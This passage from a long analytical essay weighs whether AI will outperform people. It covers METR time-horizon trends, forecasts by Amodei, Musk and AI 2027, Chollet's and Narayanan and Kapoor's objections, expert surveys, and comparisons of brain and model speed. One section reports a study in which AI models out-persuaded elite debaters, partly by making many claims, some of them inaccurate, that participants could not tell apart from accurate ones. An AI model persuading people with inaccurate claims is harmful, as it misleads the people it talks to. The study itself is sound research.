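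Some evidence suggests that AI progress has accelerated at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an investigation there by METR, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, wrote that a naive extrapolation "implies superintelligence within a year" (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

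Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, but it concedes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. An index of easily checked tasks from one company is a reason to take earlier dates seriously, but it is a poor basis for choosing a specific date.

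### From software to every task

The formula for $T$ also shows why many objections to METR's graph weaken its forecasts less than they seem to. If the true horizon is ten times shorter than the measured one, every forecast date moves later by $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings, which is 13 or 23 months depending on the doubling time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. That is a reason to expect later dates, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends with very different horizons. On a kind of task where machines' horizon was a thousand times shorter, they would reach a given length three to six years later.

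This is the best case for extending the trend to every task, and it depends on the gap being a constant factor. Kwa and colleagues found some support for that. They scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the surroundings change during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the cleaner half.

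Companies' records of their own work are less encouraging. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) completed internal research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's rate, but in October it was still nearly twenty times shorter than a work week.

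Familiarity with the work could explain much of the difference in level. METR times people who are new to a project, and on a small set of its own software problems, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take an insider 2 to 8 hours.

The trend looks worse for reliable performance. The same rough calculation moves OpenAI's 80% horizon only from about 13 minutes to about 16, though these numbers are shaky because it has to extend the curve well below two hours. Naam uses more detailed data and allows for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. He also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, and about 9 for Google. He calculates that horizons predicted from the Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times longer, and says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.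 If so, the delay between succeeding half the time and succeeding reliably is getting longer, and the second row of the table is too early for this kind of work. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved, which would distort any trend.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. A score of zero gives no growth rate to extrapolate. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Growth might be slower on such tasks because developers have made much of their recent progress in programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success immediately.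 METR's graph mostly covers tasks that can be checked this way.

### The forecasts and their record

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told a summit in India in February 2026 that AI models were only "a small number of years" from surpassing most humans at most cognitive things. The News International's *AI to overtake human brainpower* reports that he compared the trend to a "Moore's Law for intelligence". He was referring to growth in what the models can do, whereas Zheng and Meister relied on Moore's Law itself, the doubling of computing power. His forecast is weaker than the claim that machines will outperform people across tasks, because "most humans" and "most things" leave out experts and a good deal of work.

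Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, goes further. In August and September 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 (NDTV Profit) and would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028 (The Free Press Journal). The second article also lists his earlier predictions. In 2017 he expected AI to outperform people at everything around 2030 to 2040. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025. That date passed, and in January 2026 he moved it to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. The milestones differ a little, but since 2024 he has placed each one roughly one or two years away, so his forecasts are weak evidence of when AI will reach them.

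The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more mixed record. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described AI systems that rapidly take over AI research. Naam says its chart had models completing, by about now, software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027, tasks that take more than a year. If "months" means at least two, a horizon of one work week is about three doublings short, or a year behind at the recent pace. But thezvi judges that the twofold acceleration at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario.

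The group moved its dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sympathetic readers differ on this. In a later post, *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

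People who hold this view can reply that the missed dates are the forecasters' errors, and that the measured trends have held. Greenblatt's account of 2025 partly supports them. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by that August, and the actual figure was far lower, but growth was still somewhat faster than the historical rate. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 10 hours by September 2026, and a doubling every four months gives about 35 hours. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours. On METR's tasks, then, extending the faster trend would have given a better forecast than Musk's or any that expected progress to level off.

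## The view that neither speed nor test scores settle the matter

Someone could accept every data point on METR's graph and still doubt that machines will outperform people at every task. Some doubters think that tests measure the wrong thing, others that language models lack something essential, and others that the world outside the computer determines how fast change happens. Any of these arguments could be wrong without weakening the others.

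### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to comparing machines with people by their skill at particular tasks. He argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task if they supply enough training data or build in enough knowledge. Skill gained this way is poor evidence of how well the system would do at anything else.

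A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn other difficult things too. We can't infer the same of a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' knowledge or from millions of practice games. Chollet uses this difference to answer an old complaint among AI researchers that whenever a computer manages something, critics decide it didn't take intelligence after all. In his view, skill at chess could never have proved that a program was intelligent, because intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, and a chess program is a product of its makers' intelligence.

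Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Chollet thinks people are born with assumptions about objects (a ball that rolls behind a sofa still exists), agents with goals, small numbers and space. Experience is the practice or data the system gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it practised on. A learner driver who has practised on one quiet street faces little generalisation difficulty if tested on that street, and a lot if tested in a foreign city. If two learners have the same priors and practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill.

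"Some range of tasks" matters because Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised too. People can find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map almost by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. In 2019 he saw no reason to think that human efficiency at learning was an upper limit, and in 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build machines that learn more efficiently. So he accepts that machines could surpass people, even though he doubts that skill at chosen tasks measures intelligence.

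*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

The bigger difficulty for Chollet's objection is that the outperformance claim is about doing tasks, whether or not that takes intelligence. Chollet accepts that task performance is the right measure when people want a system only to do that exact task. If developers could produce skill at every task, one after another, machines would outperform people everywhere without being intelligent in his sense. His objection applies when a task keeps changing, or when nobody anticipated it and so collected data for it. It therefore weakens the claim that one system will beat people at all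 tasks more than the claim that each task will have some machine that beats them. Chollet built a set of puzzles, ARC, to test machines on tasks they haven't been prepared for.

### What language models might lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus both object to language models in particular. Marcus has argued for years that neural networks pick up statistical patterns from their training data and become unreliable on cases unlike the ones they were trained on. He would like developers to combine neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI programs. LeCun argues that text leaves out much of what a small child learns by watching things fall and knocking them over. He wants machines to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data, so that they could predict the results of several possible actions before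 choosing one.

Both men object to a method, but the claim that machines will outperform people doesn't depend on any particular method. LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people eventually. If language models are a dead end, METR's trend should flatten at some point until somebody finds a better approach, and it hasn't flattened yet. But a critic could attribute the recent gains to something other than text prediction, because today's agents also run programs and check the results, and their developers have trained them heavily with reinforcement learning.

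### From methods to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish methods, such as language models, from applications, which are the products people build with them, and from diffusion, the spread of those products through society. In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives an example from programming, where language models are the method, an AI code editor is an application, and the early adopters are individuals who use AI to make simple apps.

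A tool that does well in testing can still fail in practice. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on doctors who had already recognised the sepsis.

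Adoption can be slow even when a product works. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly forty years to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

None of this is evidence against the outperformance claim, which is about what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them. The outside world matters to the claim when it limits what machines can learn. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed a few hours to surpass every human player. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep the practice safe. Much of what people in an organisation know is not written down, and a machine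 learning to improve economic policy might have to experiment on people. These obstacles would slow even a very fast learner, though they don't show that it would never reach human performance.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could be gradual, at least at first, without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, because an AI system might help its owner redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do.

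### How much room there is above people

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are far ahead at chess, where slow calculation holds people back, but they think few real tasks are like that. Most don't require fast reactions or long calculations. In many others, they argue, chance causes unavoidable errors, and people already perform close to the best possible level.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes two kinds of task that leave little room to outperform people. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do them very well. Narayanan and Kapoor put two tasks in the second group, predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

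In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. On average, the debaters shifted ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the models shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

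Forty-three debaters who had lost to the AI came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. At full speed it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, the estimated difference between its score and the coached debaters' was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12.

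So speed improved the result in a task very different from chess. The benefit must have a limit, because a person has to read the replies. At the 28 to 45 bits per second that Zheng and Meister give for reading, 294 words take between about half a minute and a minute, so an AI that wrote even faster would gain little. The result was better only in the sense of being more persuasive. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made more inaccurate claims. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

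Hackenburg and colleagues also tested persuasion with real money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The study doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, because giving away part of a pound is hardly acting against one's own interests. They had already made the same objection to an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity. Their reasons for the prediction are less well supported. They held that speed is irrelevant in most areas and that trained people are close to the limit, but in text conversations between strangers, at least, speed mattered a great deal and the experts were well short of the limit.

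Whether people are close to the limit in forecasting is still an open question. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses a scale on which an average person scores 0 and perfect foresight scores about 100. He puts the best AI forecaster at about 30, professional human forecasters at 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. Alexander then makes three guesses at the highest score AI could reach, each based on an earlier advance:

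| Assumed size of AI's advance over the best people | Highest AI score | Its average estimate for an event that happens, where a market of skilled forecasters says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the advance from simple statistical models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the advance from professional forecasters to the best human team | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the gap between the best people and the best play in chess | 85 | 62% |

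Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects less. In that study the markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings, so there may be little left to predict. Alexander replies that sports leagues put great effort into keeping teams evenly matched, which makes their games unusually hard to predict. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals' forecasts improve on a blind guess of 50% by about three times as much as the markets' sports forecasts did.

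Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He says some of his figures come from back-of-the-envelope calculations he did with AI's help, so the table is only a rough guide. If it is about right, people haven't reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, but many newspaper readers wouldn't notice the remaining gains, even though a gambler would value them.

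Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and argue that AI is not the more intelligent of the two in any useful sense. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly recommends combining human forecasters with AI, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. The combination supports the case for people only if the person adds something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

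### The slower forecasts

Experts in surveys give later dates than Musk or the AI Futures Project, but their dates depend heavily on the questions asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

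In September 2026, AI Impacts published the latest round of the survey series by Grace and colleagues, which respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

| What has to happen | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
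| A model completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | superforecasters | 2028 |
| The same | experts | 2030 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | AI Impacts' respondents | 2042 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, provided this happens before 2100 | superforecasters | 2047 |
| The same | experts | 2050 |
| Machines could take over every occupation | AI Impacts' respondents | 2098 |

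The same expert panel gave both 2030 and 2050 in the same few weeks, so the twenty years between them come from the question. The AGI dates also leave out the possibility that it doesn't happen this century. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement by 2100 and, if it came, a 50% chance of it by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall chance reaches one half only around 2057. (Medians don't combine exactly, so this is approximate.)

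A more demanding definition can come with an earlier date. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The AGI definition does neither, yet the experts' date for AGI is eight years later than the date for HLMI. The two dates come from different people answering different kinds of question. AI Impacts asked when machines would reach the milestone, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that they had, and that agreement could come later than the milestone itself. After a blogger called titotal criticised an earlier question that also asked panellists to predict other people's views, the Institute's staff revised the report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

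Survey results also depend on who answers, but it is hard to tell in which direction this skews them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. A median can also hide wide disagreement. In 2025, the Institute asked experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%.

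The survey record suggests that experts have predicted high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) too late. Their median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. If forecasters use the evidence well, their forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier, but this one has moved earlier every time. Different researchers answered in each round, so three revisions don't prove a bias, but they did move the median 19 years earlier over eight years.

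The Institute's panel made a forecast that could be tested sooner. Its experts predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's suite by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

The panel's 2030 date may already have proved too late. Mythos's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon of 16 hours. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, whose 50% horizon is reportedly about a 40-hour work week, its 80% horizon is about eight hours. It would then have reached the milestone about four years before the median expert's date and two years before the superforecasters'. This calculation relies on a third-hand figure and an assumed ratio, so it gives reason to doubt the 2030 date but doesn't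 prove that a model has reached the milestone.

The experts have also raised their expectations of AI's effects. They now give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and a 35% chance that it will matter more. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare AI to electricity.

Higher test results than forecast are less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than for the panel, because they never expected the tests to stay hard. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out what the two camps agree on. Both expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028. Unless strong AGI arrives first, they also expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, because rare errors are so hard to eliminate. An AI that handled routine work reliably before 2030 would count against them in a way that another high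 test score would not.

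## How large the speed gap is in comparable units

Bostrom's factor of ten million compares processor clock speeds with neuron firing rates, while the factor of a few hundred implied by Zheng and Meister's kilobit figures compares output, so the two should not be expected to match. A fair comparison needs a task that people and machines both do and one rule for counting bits. Writing English is the obvious choice, because researchers have measured people at it and language models mostly produce text.

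### What 10 bits per second leaves out

Neuroscientists disagree about the human figure. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He said that if those are included, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". He and a colleague, Pruszynski, make the same objection in a published Comment. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises their argument that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's throughput. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei agrees with Zheng and Meister and called their argument "pretty airtight".

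Zheng and Meister had already answered a related objection, that images people never consciously notice might still leave a lot of information in the brain. Their example is an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw stripes up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of a possible 180. Their visual cortex partly rewired itself in response. Even if it adapted perfectly, all it learned was that angles fall in the narrower range, which is worth

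$$\log_2 \frac{180}{40} \approx 2 \text{ bits}.$$

The number is small because the same statistics hold across a whole scene, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for every point.

That reply covers what the brain learns from unnoticed images, but Sauerbrei's point is about the signals that move the body. A better reply is Zheng and Meister's rule that only variations that matter to the task count as signal. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* applies the rule to a Rubik's Cube. A skilled solver decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which practised sequence to use. Each turn also requires a grip, coordinated muscles and corrections by touch, but these just carry out a decision that has already been counted.

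I don't think the rule helps them when someone trips on a kerb. Staying upright is then the task, and small movements of the ankle and hip decide whether the person succeeds, so by Zheng and Meister's own rule those movements are signal. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, offers a rough count of how many bits posture might take. It considers 14 groups of joints, gives each 10 possible positions, and records them 10 times a second:

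$$14 \times \log_2 10 \times 10 \approx 465 \text{ bits/s}.$$

At that level of detail the result must be too high, because the calculation treats every position as equally likely at every moment, when a knee is usually close to where it was a tenth of a second ago. But measuring positions more finely would raise the result, and with 100 positions per joint the same calculation gives 930 bits per second. The only measured figure here for reflexive movement is 0.62 bits per second, which Zheng and Meister calculated from published recordings of a tethered fly trying to turn as its surroundings rotated. That figure covers one dimension of flight control, and they allow that a freely moving insect may do better. We can't infer much about a person walking from either number, so the unconscious part of human throughput could plausibly be anywhere from a few bits per second to several hundred.

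Zheng and Meister make a stronger case against claims that some people can deliberately take in far more than 10 bits per second. In one report, a single person looked at a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye for two minutes, and on another day combined the remembered pattern with one shown to the other eye. Memorizing the dots that quickly would require taking in about 100 bits per second. No supporting reports have followed, and anyone with such a memory ought to win every memory contest. Another claim involves an artist who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have acquired $10^4$ bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second.

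Their highest figure for output is 39 bits per second, for speech. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, measured conversational English at about 13 bits per second, using a language model to estimate how surprising each word was given the words before it. The higher figure takes less account of context, which lets a listener predict much of what is coming. The lower figure is an average over a few seconds of talk, and some seconds carry much more information than others. It is also an upper bound, because gestures and surroundings help listeners predict too.

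So 10 bits per second is a reasonable figure for deliberate work with words, though most people type more slowly than that. The New York Times reports that 168,000 volunteers in a typing study averaged 51 words a minute, which is a little over 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

### Why clock rate is not thinking speed

A processor's clock is a regular electrical signal that keeps its circuits in step. Language models run on graphics processors, chips that do a great many multiplications at once. One of these, Nvidia's A100, ticks 1.41 billion times a second. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces what happens between a tick and a finished token:

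1. The chip has to fetch numbers from memory. That takes about 30 ticks from the nearest store and 200 to 350 from the next one.
2. The basic step of a language model is a matrix multiplication, which combines a whole table of weights with the numbers computed so far. With all the delays added up, even the smallest takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,300 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
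3. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must wait for the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds.
4. The result is one token. The model can't start on the next until it has chosen this one, so it produces about 50 a second.

In the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce a token, the processor's clock ticks about 28 million times, while a neuron that fires 200 times a second could fire four times. Producing a single token therefore uses up nearly all of the ten-million-fold speed advantage that Bostrom describes.

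Sequential steps make a better comparison than ticks. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs little more than a hundred sequential steps per second, while the model in the post performs 10,000, so the machine is about a hundred times faster. The steps are not the same kind of thing, however. A matrix multiplication does far more than one neuron does when it fires, but billions of neurons are active during each of the brain's steps.

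A model can exceed fifty tokens a second if its operator is willing to use the chip less efficiently. If every multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the 200 needed for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would produce about 1,100 tokens a second, though only a small model could work that way on one chip. Chips designed for short delays have passed 1,000 tokens a second with smaller models.

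An engineer who works on AI chips argues in the comments that a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network could run about a million times as fast as the brain. Built this way, a network of 175 billion weights would need roughly 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, the A100's successor. The original poster objects that a single chip with $10^{15}$ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer would split the work across thousands of smaller chips. Each chip could then run at a high clock speed, but every token would still have to wait for signals to travel through all of them.

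This exchange slightly supports the speed view, because it suggests that economics limits today's token speeds more than physics does. But the engineer doesn't expect anyone to build the machine, since the same silicon earns far more in slower hardware that many users share.

### From tokens to bits

A token is about four characters long, so the typist's arithmetic carries over directly. For a model that writes 100 tokens a second,

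$$100\ \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{s}} \times 4\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{token}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 400\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

That rate is 40 times the fast typist's and slightly over 90 times the average volunteer's. To reach Zheng and Meister's "kilobits", the model would have to write at least 250 tokens a second.

The 1 bit per character is the weakest number in this calculation. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter for English. At 1.5, the typist would produce 15 bits per second and the model 600, so the ratio would still be 40. The ratio changes only if one of them writes more predictable English than the other.

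A model has to write its tokens one after another, but it can process all the tokens of a text it reads together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that current models can take in several books within seconds. Suppose that means three books of 90,000 words in ten seconds. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, the model takes in 135,000 bits per second, compared with 28 to 45 for a person.

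| What is compared | Person | Machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron firings and clock ticks, per second | 200 | 2 billion | 10 million times |
| Sequential steps per second | about 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| Writing at 50 tokens a second | 10 bits/s | 200 bits/s | 20 times |
| Writing at 100 tokens a second | 10 bits/s | 400 bits/s | 40 times |
| Writing at 1,100 tokens a second | 10 bits/s | 4,400 bits/s | 440 times |
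| Reading, on the assumptions above | 28–45 bits/s | 135,000 bits/s | 3,000–5,000 times |

Including arithmetic would greatly widen the table's range. The clock-speed post estimates that machines are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying 32-bit numbers (about ten digits long), but only about twenty times faster at writing. Because the gap varies so much by task, I see no point in looking for a single figure. On the tasks that language models have recently taken on, they are tens or hundreds of times faster than people when they have to write, and thousands of times faster when they only have to read.

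Machines may have no lead over people in movement when both are measured in bits per second. If Paradromics' figure of 465 bits per second were right, a person crossing a room would produce more bits per second than a chatbot writing 100 tokens a second. The two rates measure different things, though, so they can't be used to rank walking above writing. A walking person should be compared with a walking robot, joint by joint.

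The 400 bits per second for writing measures how fast text appears, but many models now write pages of working before they answer. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working and then a 100-token answer takes 51 seconds at 100 tokens a second. If only the answer matters to the task, the model produces 400 bits in 51 seconds, or about 8 bits per second, which is slightly slower than the typist, who is only copying. Someone who thought for an hour before typing the same answer would manage about 0.1 bits per second, so the model would be some 70 times faster.

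Speed also trades off against quality. A model with fewer layers does fewer multiplications in sequence, so it writes faster but usually worse. A fair comparison therefore has to hold quality fixed, and none of the rates above do that.

### More copies, same wait

The other way to get more bits per second is to run more copies. A chip can work on many conversations during the same 20 milliseconds, and a company can buy more chips. A thousand copies at 100 tokens a second produce 400,000 bits per second, as much as 40,000 fast typists. It takes 250,000 copies to reach $10^8$ bits per second, which is ten million times one fast typist's rate.

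Running more copies does not speed up any single line of reasoning, though. If a proof takes 10,000 tokens and each step depends on the ones before, one copy needs 100 seconds to write it, and having 250,000 copies does not reduce that time. The extra copies add nothing if one copy would get the proof right on the first attempt. If that attempt is likely to fail and a computer can check the results, the other copies could usefully try other proofs in the meantime. They could also work on separate lemmas (smaller results that the proof relies on), if the proof can be divided that way.

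Meister told Scientific American that if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second, the gap between what their senses gather and what they do with it "wouldn't be as big as it is". Such a person would process 10,000 bits per second, 25 times as much as our single copy of the model, but would finish each thought no faster than anyone else.

When the machine side of a comparison is a whole data centre, it is easy to forget that there are many people too. If all 8 billion people typed at 10 bits per second, matching their combined output would take 200 million copies of the model.

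### Computing power

The speed view relies heavily on computing power, so the comparison also needs an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as the brain does. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, including Meister, and considered four methods of estimating the number.

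The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. A rough calculation can start from Zheng and Meister's figure of $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on a few signals a second, and a computer needs a few operations to model each signal, the computer has to perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Carlsmith finds estimates between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ plausible. The estimate depends heavily on how much of the detail inside neurons matters.

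The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up the computing power that job requires to the whole brain. If a program needed $10^{13}$ FLOP/s to do the work of one hundredth of the brain, the whole brain would need $10^{15}$. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it isn't clear everything the visual cortex does, or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain.

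The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, which at body temperature is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing the equivalent of more than $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, but several of the experts were quite confident in it.

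The communication method uses the amount of information moving within the brain as evidence of how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, mainly to encourage others to work on it.

He concludes that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. He calls the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

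In 2008, IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory became the first supercomputer to reach $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Today a single H100 has about the same computing power, although its figure is for less precise arithmetic. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the world has had enough raw computing power to match a brain since 2008. Yet neither Roadrunner nor the much faster supercomputers that soon followed led to a machine that could do whatever a person can. Either matching a brain takes a good deal more than $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, or computing power isn't enough by itself.

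Carlsmith's caveats favour the second explanation, at least in part. His estimate assumes that the computer also has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, but real machines often fall short on both. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step. Somebody also has to produce the software, which in machine learning takes far more computing than running it. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about $10^{10}$ FLOP to classify a picture, but its training took about $10^{19}$, a billion times as many.

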